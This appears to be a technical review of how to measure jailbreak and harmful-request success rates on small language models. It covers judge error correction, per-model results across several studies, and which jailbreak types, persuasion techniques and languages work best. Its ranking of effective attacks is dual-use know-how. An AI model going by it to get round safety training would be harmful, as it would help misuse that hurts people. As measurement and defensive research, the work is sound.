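Kaya's judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, missed about half of the harmful replies (a sensitivity of about 0.5), though 86% to 92% of the replies it flagged were harmful. It flagged 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, while Kaya labelled 38.3% as harmful. Much of the gap came from a 128-token limit, which cut off many replies just as the model began to comply. Kaya labelled those replies harmful, but the judge tended to flag a reply only if it contained the harmful content itself. The judge and Kaya disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that hit the limit and 12.9% of those that ended sooner. Kaya was the only human labeller, so part of the gap may come from how one person read unclear cases.

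### Correcting the rate

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, simple algebra can correct the ASR. Flagged replies are either harmful ones that the judge caught or harmless ones that it flagged by mistake. As Chouldechova and colleagues write it, on average:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

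true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Pal measured an ASR of 16% for Llama 3.2 1B on direct prompts. If the judge has the sensitivity of 0.90 and false-positive rate of 1% that Pal assumes, the true rate is (0.16 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 17%. The published false-positive rate for this style of judge, measured on other replies, is about 12%, which would make the true rate (0.16 − 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.12), or about 5%.

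Nobody measured these error rates on Llama 3.2 1B's replies, so neither 17% nor 5% is a finding. Pal argues that 12% is too high for direct prompts because most of the replies are refusals that are easy to score. That seems reasonable but is also untested. The table also includes a less sensitive judge, roughly like Kaya's, and a higher observed rate.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | True rate if 16% observed | True rate if 45% observed |
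|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1% | 17% | 49% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 5% | 42% |
| 0.50 | 3% | 28% | 89% |

False positives matter most when the observed rate is low, because most replies are then harmless and any of them could be flagged by mistake. If the observed rate is below the assumed false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number, which means the assumption is wrong or the sample is too small. Missed harm matters more when the observed rate is high.

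Gao and Schwinn's team use a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harm that the judge missed. Precision also changes with the model under test. Gao's classifier had a precision of 0.835 on replies that were 45% harmful. If another model gave harmful replies only 5% of the time, a classifier with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would flag about 20% of its replies, and only a quarter of those would be harmful. Multiplying 20% by 0.835 would give an ASR of about 17%, more than three times the true rate. Precision should therefore be measured on the same model and the same kind of prompts as the ASR.

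### A procedure for small models

Most tests need only three labels: refusal, harmful answer and incoherent. A reply is a refusal if the model clearly withholds what the prompt asked for, even if it redirects to something safe. It is a harmful answer if the model provides some of what the prompt asked for or clearly starts to. Kaya, Mu and Schwinn's team all count partial answers as harmful. A reply that makes no sense as either is incoherent.

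Confused replies that contain harmful fragments are the hardest to score, so it is best to choose a rule for them before reading any replies. One workable rule is to label such a reply harmful if a fragment really helps with the request, and incoherent otherwise. The choice of rule can change the result a great deal. Qwen2.5-0.5B had an ASR of 70.8% on Pal's jailbreak prompts, but Pal's worst-case check, which subtracts the share of unclear replies, lowers it to 39.7%.

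Most ready-made judges have only two labels, so finding incoherent replies requires a separate check. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) describes a simple automatic one, used on Qwen3-1.7B, which marks a reply as incoherent if too many of its three-word sequences repeat. This catches loops, but it takes a language model or a person to spot fluent text about the wrong subject. For the harmful label, a classifier like *HarmBench*'s or a large language model with a detailed rubric is better than keywords or a small model. A tester who plans to use a guard model as a filter should pick a different judge, since the guard model would miss the same replies in both roles. It also helps to mark replies that hit the length limit and rerun some of them with a higher limit.

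Next, a person should check a sample of replies from each model without seeing the judge's labels. Pal recommends checking at least 10% of them. The sample has to include replies that the judge didn't flag, because reading only the flagged ones can't reveal missed harm. Suppose the judge flags 64 of 400 replies and leaves 336. A person reads 40 from each group at random, and finds 30 harmful replies among the flagged ones and 2 among the rest. Scaling up gives:

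estimated harmful replies = 64 × 30/40 + 336 × 2/40 = 48 + 16.8 ≈ 65

The estimated 64.8 harmful replies are 16.2% of the 400, almost the same as the judge's 16%, even though a quarter of the replies it flagged were harmless. The judge caught 48 of the 64.8 harmful replies, a sensitivity of 74%, and wrongly flagged 16 of the 335.2 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 5%. Its false positives and missed harmful replies nearly cancelled out here, but there is no reason to expect that with the next model.

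The estimate depends heavily on just 2 missed replies. It would have been 12% if the person had found none, and about 20% if they had found 4. Any further reading should therefore go to the replies that the judge didn't flag.

The published result should include the number of replies under each label, the judge's name and settings, the size of the human-checked sample, and the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each model. It should also show the uncorrected ASR next to the corrected one. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend separate error rates for each jailbreak method, because some methods produce more of the strange text that judges mislabel. Replies to direct prompts need their own sample for the same reason.

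## Testing direct harmful requests

Direct requests should be the easiest harmful prompts to refuse. Yi and colleagues sent them to 13 small models, and Wang and colleagues sent them to 59. Both groups found the same models to be worst, but they reported very different rates of harmful answers from the better ones.

### How the two studies worked

Yi and colleagues tested two Llama 3.2 models, three smaller relatives of Llama (TinyLlama, MobileLlama and MobiLlama), two models from Microsoft's Phi-3 series, three from the MiniCPM family and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They added three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for comparison. Every model received the harmful prompts from five public sets: AdvBench, StrongREJECT, MaliciousInstruct, the unsafe part of XSTest, and DAN, which covers 13 restricted scenarios. The models ran with greedy decoding and no system prompt, and the 8-billion-parameter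 version of Llama Guard 3 classified the replies. The overall attack success rate (ASR) is the unweighted average of the rates on the five sets, so the 100 prompts in MaliciousInstruct count as much as the 313 in StrongREJECT.

Wang and colleagues tested far more models with far fewer prompts. Their 59 models, all trained to follow instructions, come from 15 families and start at 135 million parameters. Each model answered the 70-question set with greedy decoding, and the *HarmBench* classifier judged the replies. They tested two larger models, Qwen3 14B and StableLM 2 12B, the same way. One of the 12 attack methods the study lists is the direct request, and the other 11 are jailbreaks.

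(These details come from the version published in November 2026. A preprint from March 2025 covered 63 models and had different headline figures, and some later papers still cite the number 63.)

### Which models answered

The table shows the ASR on direct requests for every small model that at least two studies tested. The last column comes from the plain-prompt half of Pal's paired test.

| Model | Yi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Pal |
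|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 63.8% | 71.4% | |
| MobileLlama 1.4B | 30.8% | 77.1% | |
| MobiLlama 1B | 21.0% | 64.3% | |
| MiniCPM 1B | 14.5% | 22.9% | |
| MiniCPM3 4B | 14.1% | 15.7% | |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7.9% | 12.9% | 11.8% |
| MiniCPM 2B | 7.6% | 18.6% | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.7% | 27.1% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 16.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.4% | 14.3% | |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 20.0% | 4.8% |
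| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.3% | 8.6% | |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.8% | 14.3% | |
| Gemma 2 2B | | 11.4% | 16.8% |

The two larger studies have the same three models at the top but agree only weakly on the order of the other ten. The rank correlation is about 0.7 across all 13 shared models but only 0.4 without the top three. Some of the disagreement is noise, because the difference between 14% and 20% on a 70-question test is four questions.

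Of the 59 models, 22 (37.3%) gave harmful answers to more than half of the direct requests. Wang and colleagues divide the model families into two groups. The stronger group consists of Llama 3.2, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, MiniCPM and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). The average attack success rate (ASR) for direct requests in these families was below 30%. Qwen2.5 1.5B had the best result, with 6 harmful answers out of 70.

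The weaker group contains TinyLlama, MobileLlama, MobiLlama, SmolLM, StableLM, H2O-Danube, Dolly, PhoneLM and Fox. Of its 30 models, 21 answered more than half of the requests, and MobileLlama 1.4B answered 54 of the 70. The grouping also reflects jailbreak results, so some models' results on direct requests don't match their group. Fox, in the weaker group, answered only 24.3% of them, while Qwen1.5 1.8B, in the stronger group, answered 52.9%.

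Versions of a model with the same name and size can answer direct harmful requests at different rates, so anyone quoting a rate should give the full version name. MiniCPM 2B comes in two versions with different final training, and one answered 18.6% of these requests while the other answered 45.7%. The seven versions of TinyLlama answered between 47.1% and 72.9%.

A high ASR is also weak evidence that the answers were useful. Wang and colleagues measured repetition in the replies that the judge had labelled harmful, as the share of three-word sequences that were repeats. For direct requests, this share was 86% for Dolly (which had an ASR of 75.7%), 35% for the latest TinyLlama and 2% for Phi-3-mini. In one example, a version of TinyLlama responded to a request about hurting people with repeated generic phrases and no specific detail.

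A low ASR can likewise come from inability instead of refusal, and neither study publishes refusal rates that would show which. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around US criminal law, checked this for one model, the original Gemma 2B. Depending on the attack method, 62.9% to 92.4% of the model's replies received the score that marks a refusal. When the model did answer, it could produce structured, specific instructions. Gemma 2B's ASR of 14.3% in the test by Wang and colleagues therefore probably reflects refusals, but it would be unsafe to assume the same of a less capable model.

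### Why one model scored 2%, 16% and 21%

Llama 3.2 1B is a popular choice for phones, and its three reported attack success rates (ASRs) for direct requests differ widely.

| | Yi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Pal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 2.0% | 21.4% | 16.0% |
| Prompts | Five public sets | 70 questions in 14 categories | 400 from AdvBench and *HarmBench*, in five categories |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 8B | *HarmBench* classifier | Classifier in the style of JailbreakBench |
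| Decoding | Greedy | Greedy | Sampling at temperature 0.6 |
| Weights | Not quantized | Not quantized | 4-bit |

Sampling error can explain the gap between the two higher figures. Fifteen harmful answers out of 70 give a 95% interval of 13% to 32%, which overlaps with Pal's interval of 12.7% to 19.9%. But the agreement may be partly luck, because the same two studies differ by about 15 points or more on Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5-mini, which is too much for sampling error to explain. The 2.0% figure is also too far from both higher figures for sampling error to explain.

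Other models show the gap too. All 13 models that Yi and colleagues tested scored higher in Wang and colleagues' study, where the lowest score for any model was 8.6%. Even the two larger models in that study scored 20.0% and 18.6%, about the same as Llama 3.2 1B. It seems that nearly every model answers some of the same questions among the 70, and that the judge counts those answers as harmful.

**Prompts.** The results from Yi and colleagues show that changing only the prompts can multiply a model's ASR by about five. MiniCPM 1B had an ASR of 5.0% on XSTest and 24.6% on StrongREJECT. Llama 3.2 1B ranged from 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct and XSTest to 5.4% on DAN, but even that highest figure is about a quarter of 21.4%.

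Twenty of the 70 questions concern advice or government decisions, and models often treat requests for advice differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of mostly larger models, found that the models refused about 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. A model that answered 53% of those 20 questions and 5% of the other 50 would have an ASR of about 19%, even though it refused nearly every request for help with a crime.

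This is only an illustration, and the results for Llama 3.2 1B fit it imperfectly. The model did comply far more often in some categories than in others. With all 12 methods pooled, its ASR was 53% for political lobbying, 47% for government decisions, 44% for economic harm, and 22% for both illegal activity and privacy violations. But the illustration leaves out political lobbying, which had the highest ASR, and the pooled figures come mostly from jailbreaks.

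Wang and colleagues compared their 70 questions with five other prompt sets, including AdvBench, and describe the results as consistent across sets. The stronger families remained "relatively robust" on all of them, which suggests that the choice of questions alone doesn't explain their high scores.

That is some evidence that the prompts aren't the main cause, but it mostly concerns how the models rank. For requests for help with crimes, the ASRs from the 70 questions and *SORRY-Bench* had a correlation of 0.94. Two sets can be that closely correlated even if one produces twice the ASR of the other. The ASRs themselves were also close in most areas. However, *SORRY-Bench* also has sections on unqualified advice and inappropriate topics, so whatever raises the ASR on the 70 questions may also raise it on *SORRY-Bench*. A better check would compare the two studies' results for Llama 3.2 1B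 on AdvBench and StrongREJECT, which both studies used.

Judges differ in what they measure. The *HarmBench* classifier checks whether the model complied, while Llama Guard checks whether the text is unsafe, so the classifier may flag a bland answer to a question about a government decision when Llama Guard does not. Such differences are common. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that some studies count any reply without an explicit refusal as a success, while others count only replies that fulfil the prompt's harmful aim.

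Mistakes by the judge could also explain part of the gap. Gao's figures for the *HarmBench* classifier imply a false-positive rate of 16% and a sensitivity of 97%. With those error rates, the observed ASR of 21.4% for Llama 3.2 1B would correspond to a true ASR of about 7%. But 16% is probably too high for direct requests, since Qwen2.5 1.5B had an ASR of only 8.6% with the same judge. Even if all six of that model's flagged replies were false positives, the false-positive rate would be about 9%, and correcting for it would lower the ASR of Llama 3.2 1B only to about 14%.

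The same reasoning limits how many harmful replies Llama Guard could have missed. It flagged 63.8% of TinyLlama's replies, so unless many of those were false alarms, it must catch at least that share of TinyLlama's harmful replies. If it caught the same share from Llama 3.2 1B, the true ASR on those prompts would be at most about 3%. Neither judge's ordinary error rate seems large enough to explain the gap alone. A difference in what the judges count as harmful could explain more of it, especially on borderline questions.

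Decoding settings and 4-bit weights cannot explain the difference between the two larger studies, which both used greedy decoding and unquantized models, but they might have affected Pal's result. The Llama 2 test by Chouldechova and colleagues suggests that sampling at temperature 0.6 would make little difference to a single try. Both larger studies also tested quantized Qwen2.5 models and found that they resisted jailbreaks about as well as the originals or slightly better. Neither finding comes from Llama 3.2 1B, and Pal did not run an unquantized copy for comparison.

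Pal's figure is the harder one to reconcile with 2.0%. The five categories were cybercrime, misinformation, fraud, harassment and weapons-related content, with no questions about legal or health advice. Many of the requests came from AdvBench, on which Yi and colleagues measured an ASR of 1.2%. The earlier correction used a false-positive rate of 12% and brought 16.0% down to about 5%, but Phi-3.5-mini's total ASR under the same judge was only 4.8%. A false-positive rate that low would leave Llama 3.2 1B at about 13%. The judge might wrongly flag more of the weaker model's replies, and the HarmBench requests might be harder to refuse, but nobody has tested either explanation.

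The gap between 2.0% and 21.4% most likely arises because the 70 questions include more borderline requests and the *HarmBench* classifier counts ordinary answers to them as harmful. Running both judges on both sets of replies would test this directly, but reading the 15 replies behind the 21.4% would be quicker. Until someone checks, "between 2% and 21%, depending on the test" describes Llama 3.2 1B more fairly than any one of the three figures, and a developer should test the model on requests that matter for the app.

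### Which categories models answered most

The 14 risk categories in the study by Wang and colleagues fall into three bands. The percentages are averages over all 59 models and 12 methods, so they are not attack success rates for direct requests.

| Band | Categories and average ASR |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Government decisions 61%, illegal activity 60%, economic harm 60%, political lobbying 56%, harm to children 52%, fraud 50% |
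| 35% to 50% | Privacy violations 48%, malware 41%, pornography 38%, financial advice 38%, physical harm 38% |
| Below 35% | Legal opinions 31%, hate speech 30%, health consultations 18% |

With five questions per category, only the highest and lowest results are reliable. For example, the 95% interval for physical harm runs from 19% to 56%, which overlaps all three bands.

The low rate for health questions is a little surprising, because *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that models declined requests for specialised advice least often. The two results may not conflict, because one study counts harmful answers and the other counts replies that don't comply. A small model's vague or confused answer about a medical problem may be neither. The low rate could also be due to the particular five questions used.

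The check against *SORRY-Bench* gives a better idea of how categories compare for direct requests. Wang and colleagues grouped the categories into four domains and found the highest ASR for potentially inappropriate topics (including political lobbying and pornography) and the lowest for hate speech. The same domains had the highest and lowest ASR on the 70 questions.

Pal reports results for direct requests, with 80 prompts per category. Gemma 2 2B gave harmful answers to 22% of fraud prompts and 21% of harassment prompts, compared with 12% and 9% for Llama 3.2 3B. Pal treats these differences as only suggestive.

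### Direct requests in other languages

Most of these tests used English, but a model that refuses a direct request in English may answer it in another language. Wang and colleagues translated the 70 questions into six languages and sent them to all 59 models. Gemma 3 270M, one of the smallest, had an ASR of 12.9% in English, 38.6% in Italian and 34.3% in Chinese. Llama 3.2 1B had a lower ASR in Italian (17.1%) than in English (21.4%), but a higher one in Chinese (25.7%).

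Both models did better in Swahili, at 8.6% and 1.4%. The authors attribute such low rates mainly to poor language skills. An app that supports several languages needs a separate test in each.

### Small models released in 2026

The newest models in the study by Wang and colleagues date from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026), a study of how individual words affect refusals, reports some results for these newer models. Before changing any words, Zhang and colleagues recorded how many OR-Bench Toxic prompts each model refused. OR-Bench Toxic is the harmful part of a benchmark designed mainly to find false refusals.

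| Model | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 445 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 596 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 619 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 615 |

The smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, refused fewer prompts than the other three, which all refused similar numbers. The set must contain at least the 619 prompts that Qwen3.5 4B refused, so Qwen3.5 0.8B refused at most 72% of it.

However, Qwen3.5 4B did not always respond to the same prompt in the same way. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten replies to each of 1,353 harmful prompts. The model refused 1,032 of the prompts in at least nine of the ten replies. It refused the other 321 in 39% of replies on average. Its overall refusal rate for a single reply was therefore between 78% and 86%.

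The remaining 14% to 22% is not an attack success rate (ASR), and some replies counted as refusals may have been harmful. The judge labeled a reply a refusal if any sentence in it declined the request, even if the model went on to help.

Gemma 4 E2B's high refusal count may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse, since it also refused more than half of the harmless questions in DeLeeuw's biology test.

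## Testing jailbreak prompts

A model that refuses a direct prompt may still answer the same request in another form. Researchers test for this with five main types of jailbreak. A fixed template is ready-made text into which any request can be inserted. Machine-optimised text is a string that a program adjusts until the model starts to comply. Persuasive rewording adds a justification for the request. Translation puts the request into a language in which the model probably had less safety training. A gradual conversation starts with harmless questions and approaches the request over several turns.

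Most jailbreak prompts are harder for a model to follow than direct prompts because they involve a long text, another language or a whole conversation, which small models sometimes can't follow.

### The same requests with and without a template

Pal sent 400 requests to twelve models, both in plain form and inside published jailbreak texts. This paired test shows most directly what jailbreak templates add to the attack success rate (ASR). The largest model with a published size had 671 billion parameters. Pal ran 4-bit copies of five small models and Qwen2.5-7B on a free cloud GPU, and used hosted services for the other six.

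The jailbreak texts came from two collections, one with 20,000 text prompts and one with 1,405 that people had shared online. The texts were paired with requests at random, and every model got the same pairs. The same classifier judged both rounds.

| Model | ASR, plain | ASR, jailbreak | Unclear replies, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% |
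| Gemma 2 2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% | 25.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Four of the five small models answered more than half of the jailbreak prompts. With 400 prompts, the sampling error is at most about 5 percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain the increases.

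Phi-3.5-mini had a much lower ASR than the other small models. It kept this lead in a stress test that subtracts all unclear replies from the ASR, scoring 16.2% while the other four scored between 36% and 44%, although Pal's abstract says the lead disappears. Pal also tested Phi-3.5-mini through a hosted service, using only the larger collection and sending the prompts from five cities. The ASR was between 28% and 34%, and the differences between cities were no larger than chance would produce. The low rate is therefore unlikely to be caused by the use of a 4-bit copy.

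### Measuring the increase with log-odds

Percentage points are a poor way to compare how much the templates affected different models. The templates added 49.6 points for Llama 3.2 1B and only 10.8 for Qwen2.5-72B, but Qwen started close to zero. Dividing the jailbreak rate by the plain rate reverses the order, with a factor of 4.1 for Llama and 7.0 for Qwen. However, the starting rate limits how high this ratio can go. Llama started at 16%, so its ratio couldn't exceed 6.25.

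Pal uses the log-odds shift instead. The odds are the chance of a harmful answer divided by the chance of any other reply. With *p*₁ as the plain ASR and *p*₂ as the jailbreak ASR:

shift = ln( p₂ / (1 − p₂) ) − ln( p₁ / (1 − p₁) )

For Llama 3.2 1B, the odds of a harmful answer were 0.160 / 0.840 = 0.190 for plain requests and 0.656 / 0.344 = 1.907 for jailbreak prompts. Their logarithms are −1.66 and 0.65, a shift of 2.30 when calculated from the unrounded values. Raising *e* to the power 2.30 gives 10, so the templates multiplied the odds by ten. The standard error of the shift is 0.17, so the 95% interval for that factor runs from about 7 to 14.

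The same tenfold increase in the odds looks very different in percentage points, depending on where a model starts:

| Plain ASR | Jailbreak ASR at ten times the odds | Increase in points | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 15 | 8.5 |
| 16% | 66% | 50 | 4.1 |
| 60% | 94% | 34 | 1.6 |

By this measure the twelve models look much more alike. The increase ranged from 7.6 to 59.0 percentage points, but the shift ranged only from 1.7 to 2.9, which multiplies the odds by 5.7 to 18.1. Small models mostly ended up with higher rates because they started higher. Qwen2.5-0.5B was the clearest exception, with the largest shift.

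The shift is unreliable when the plain ASR is close to zero. About 7 of Qwen2.5-72B's answers to the 400 plain requests counted as harmful, and a judge with a false-positive rate just under 2% could have flagged all 7 by mistake. The formula also fails when an ASR is 0% or 100%. The odds factor doesn't show how often a model gives a harmful answer, so a tester should publish both ASRs next to it.

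### Results by type of jailbreak

Yi and colleagues tried five jailbreak methods on their 13 small models, including the typed-character pictures that confused TinyLlama and a template that sets the request in a fictional scene. These are the results for five of the models:

| Type | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 3B | Phi-3.5-mini | MiniCPM3 4B | MobiLlama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 14.1% | 21.0% |
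| Machine-optimised text | 2.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 2.0% | 28.0% |
| Typed-character picture | 7.5% | 5.8% | 24.9% | 41.8% | 23.4% |
| Fictional-scene template | 10.0% | 76.0% | 30.0% | 62.0% | 4.0% |
| Machine-adjusted template | 5.0% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% | 21.0% |
| Translation | 12.4% | 21.1% | 26.0% | 16.5% | 8.2% |
| Average of the five jailbreaks | 7.4% | 50.4% | 29.8% | 35.1% | 16.9% |

Direct tests don't reliably predict which small model will best resist jailbreaks. Qwen2.5 3B had the lowest direct ASR of the 13 models but the highest average jailbreak ASR. TinyLlama had the highest direct ASR but averaged 35.2% under jailbreaks. Across all 13, the rank correlation between the direct and jailbreak results is about zero. It was 0.96 in Pal's test, but that test included much larger models that did well in both rounds.

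An average across jailbreaks can also hide a weakness to one of them. MiniCPM3 4B almost never gave a harmful answer to machine-optimised text but gave one to 62% of prompts with the fictional scene.

Wang and colleagues report that 61.0% of their 59 small models had an average ASR above 40%, but this average includes the direct prompt along with the 11 jailbreak methods, which lowers it for models that refuse most direct requests. Without the direct prompt, five more models would average above 40%, including Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B.

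The next table groups the 12 methods by type. StableLM 2 1.6B had the highest average of all 59 models.

| Type | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 3B | Phi-3.5-mini | StableLM 2 1.6B | MobiLlama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 21% | 14% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
| Fixed templates | 7% | 31% | 28% | 59% | 9% |
| Machine-optimised text (mean of five methods) | 19% | 33% | 28% | 71% | 53% |
| Machine-adjusted templates (mean of two) | 39% | 76% | 55% | 73% | 32% |
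| Persuasive rewording | 36% | 45% | 33% | 50% | 34% |
| Repeated rewording by another model | 66% | 63% | 63% | 84% | 21% |
| Gradual conversation | 47% | 47% | 41% | 46% | 9% |
| Average of all 12 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 68% | 39% |

The most effective method used another language model to reword the request repeatedly in response to the target's replies. It had an ASR above 60% on most of the 59 models. This method had 20 rounds per request, and one of the machine-adjusted template methods averaged about 220, while the direct prompt got a single try. Some of the difference between the rows therefore comes from the number of attempts. The fixed-template figures are low partly because each is an average over five templates per question, not the share of questions for which at least one template worked.

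### Three jailbreak rates for one model

Three studies tested Llama 3.2 1B with different jailbreaks. Its average attack success rate was 7.4% across five methods in the study by Yi and colleagues, 29.1% across 11 methods plus direct prompts in the study by Wang and colleagues, and 65.6% in Pal's study, which used only ready-made jailbreak texts.

The choice of methods can't explain everything, because the studies also disagree about individual methods. Both Yi's and Wang's teams used the same published way of optimising text, and Llama 3.2 1B had an ASR of 2.0% in one study and 42.9% in the other. A shared method for adjusting templates gave 5.0% and 30.0%. The results for ready-made jailbreak texts are even further apart:

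| Model | Wang and colleagues, fixed templates | Pal, published jailbreaks | Pal, minus all unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.4% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.9% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.9% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 37.7% | 65.2% | 43.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 28.0% | 25.4% | 16.2% |

Even the strictest way of scoring unclear replies leaves a wide gap for the two Llama models and Qwen. The jailbreak texts, requests, judges and number formats all differed, and Pal's larger collection of jailbreaks also contains persuasive prompts.

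Phi-3.5-mini is the only model with similar results in both studies. It is also the only local model that Pal describes as using greedy decoding, which Wang and colleagues used for every model. Sampling may therefore have raised the other models' rates in Pal's test. But this evidence comes from only one model, and the Llama 2 results from Chouldechova and colleagues suggest the opposite.

The studies still disagree when the effect of jailbreaks is measured as a shift in log-odds. For Llama 3.2 1B, jailbreaks multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 4 in Yi's data, 1.6 in Wang's (leaving the direct prompt out of the average) and 10 in Pal's. The shift is useful for comparing models within one study, but it doesn't correct for differences in method between studies.

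The three figures don't establish a single jailbreak rate for Llama 3.2 1B. Someone choosing a model can compare rates from the same study. Developers releasing an app have to decide which jailbreaks their users are likely to try.

### When confusion looks like safety

Some weak models appear to become safer when they receive a jailbreak prompt. MobiLlama 1B gave harmful answers to 64.3% of Wang and colleagues' direct prompts but in 8.6% of their gradual conversations. The half-billion-parameter version's rate fell from 52.9% to 1.4%, or one question out of 70. It seems unlikely that models that answer most direct harmful requests have learned to resist a more elaborate approach.

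Wang and colleagues suspected that the models had lost track of the conversation. They used another language model to score each reply's relevance to the harmful goal from 1 to 3. The families that seemed best at resisting complex jailbreaks had the lowest scores, and their scores fell the most between direct prompts and jailbreaks. A refusal might also get a low relevance score, so this evidence isn't conclusive by itself. But MobileLlama and MobiLlama also gave meaningless replies like those Yi and colleagues found from TinyLlama. MobileLlama's ASR was 30.8% for direct prompts and 7.5% for translated ones.

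Unclear replies can still be harmful. In Pal's test, Qwen2.5-0.5B had both the largest share of unclear replies and the highest attack success rate (ASR). For cybercrime prompts, 35.0% of its replies were unclear and 88.3% counted as harmful, so at least 23% must have been both.

Pal also looked for signs of this confusion inside two models, using 120 pairs of refusals and compliant replies. Pal recorded the model's internal values at the last token of each reply, then measured the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. For Phi-3.5-mini, the distance fell from 6.78 with plain requests to 3.97 with jailbreak prompts, so the groups remained easy to tell apart. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 1.58 to 0.36, so the groups overlapped almost completely. This fits the idea that templates weaken the smaller model's distinction between refusing and complying. The evidence is only suggestive,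 because the two models differ in much more than size and Pal didn't test whether changing these values would change the replies.

Direct harmful prompts usually work on MobiLlama 1B, so misusing it doesn't require a gradual conversation. A low jailbreak ASR is therefore reassuring only if the direct ASR is also low and most of the replies are real refusals. Testers can check whether a model is confused by putting harmless requests into the same templates or translations. If it can't answer those sensibly, its low ASR for harmful requests is weak evidence of effective safety training. The apparent safety could then disappear in a later version that follows instructions better.

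### How good the harmful answers were

Many of the harmful answers were repetitive, as were some of the answers to direct prompts. Wang and colleagues measured the share of three-word sequences that were repeated. Averaged over all 12 methods, it was above 40% in most of the weaker model families and about 80% for Dolly, but below 5% for the two larger models in the study.

Jailbreaks can increase repetition. For Qwen1.5 0.5B, the repetition rate was 8% in harmful answers to direct prompts, 43% in gradual conversations and 54% with one kind of machine-adjusted template. The rate for Llama 3.2 1B varied less. It was 17% for direct prompts and 17% on average, but reached 37% with another kind of adjusted template.

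Common measures of fluency can miss repetition. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, is low for fluent writing but also for a sentence repeated over and over. Dolly and Fox scored well on perplexity and on coherence between sentences because their replies were repetitive, so it is better to measure repetition directly or read the replies.

Wang and colleagues conclude that these jailbreaks do limited practical harm because many small models can't write detailed, usable answers. That is plausible for the weakest models and for requests that need accurate instructions. It applies less to harassment or hate speech, where a short, clumsy message can do damage. But Llama 3.2 and the small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 produced harmful answers that were readable and not very repetitive. None of these measures shows whether the instructions would work,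 and someone who knows the subject would have to judge that.

### Persuasive requests in Indian languages

Among small models, the language barrier may protect a larger one much less. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) started with 300 harmful questions in ten risk categories. They used GPT-5.1 to reword each question once with each of six persuasion techniques, then translated the results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, which gave 7,200 prompts. They tested five models on these prompts, but only one of the models, Gemma 3 4B, is small. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as harmful.

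| Language | Gemma 3 4B, harmful | Gemma 3 4B, refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 81.7% | 9.6% |
| Hindi | 75.3% | 11.9% |
| Marathi | 74.6% | 14.1% |
| Punjabi | 64.0% | 20.1% |
| Average | 73.9% | 13.9% |

On average, another 6.5% of the replies complied only in part. Counting these as harmful, as several of the studies of judges do, would raise the average ASR to about 80%. The judge was somewhat stricter than human reviewers, labelling 73% of 400 replies from the five models harmful compared with their 67%, but correcting for this difference wouldn't change the overall result.

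Persuasion raised Gemma's ASR by an average of 31.6 points across the four Indian languages compared with plain versions of the questions, which implies a plain ASR of about 42%. Gemma was safer in English than in the Indian languages when the questions were plain, but with persuasion its English ASR averaged 85%, higher than in any of the four. Good results on direct English prompts were therefore a poor predictor of how the model would handle persuasive ones.

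The lower rate in Punjabi may not reflect better safety training. When Mondal and colleagues repeated the Punjabi prompts about illegal activity with an instruction to reply in English, the ASR rose from 68.9% to 82.2%. They don't name the model, but the 68.9% figure and its breakdown match Gemma 3 4B exactly. Gemma seems to have understood many of these requests but been less able to write a full harmful answer in Punjabi.

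Very small models seem to have more trouble with such languages. When Wang and colleagues sent their 70 direct prompts in Bengali, the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to none of them, compared with 12.9% and 22.9% in English. Poor language skills may be the reason, as with the low rates in Swahili. Gemma 3 4B's high rate in Bengali fits that explanation, since a larger model is more likely to understand the request and write a usable reply.

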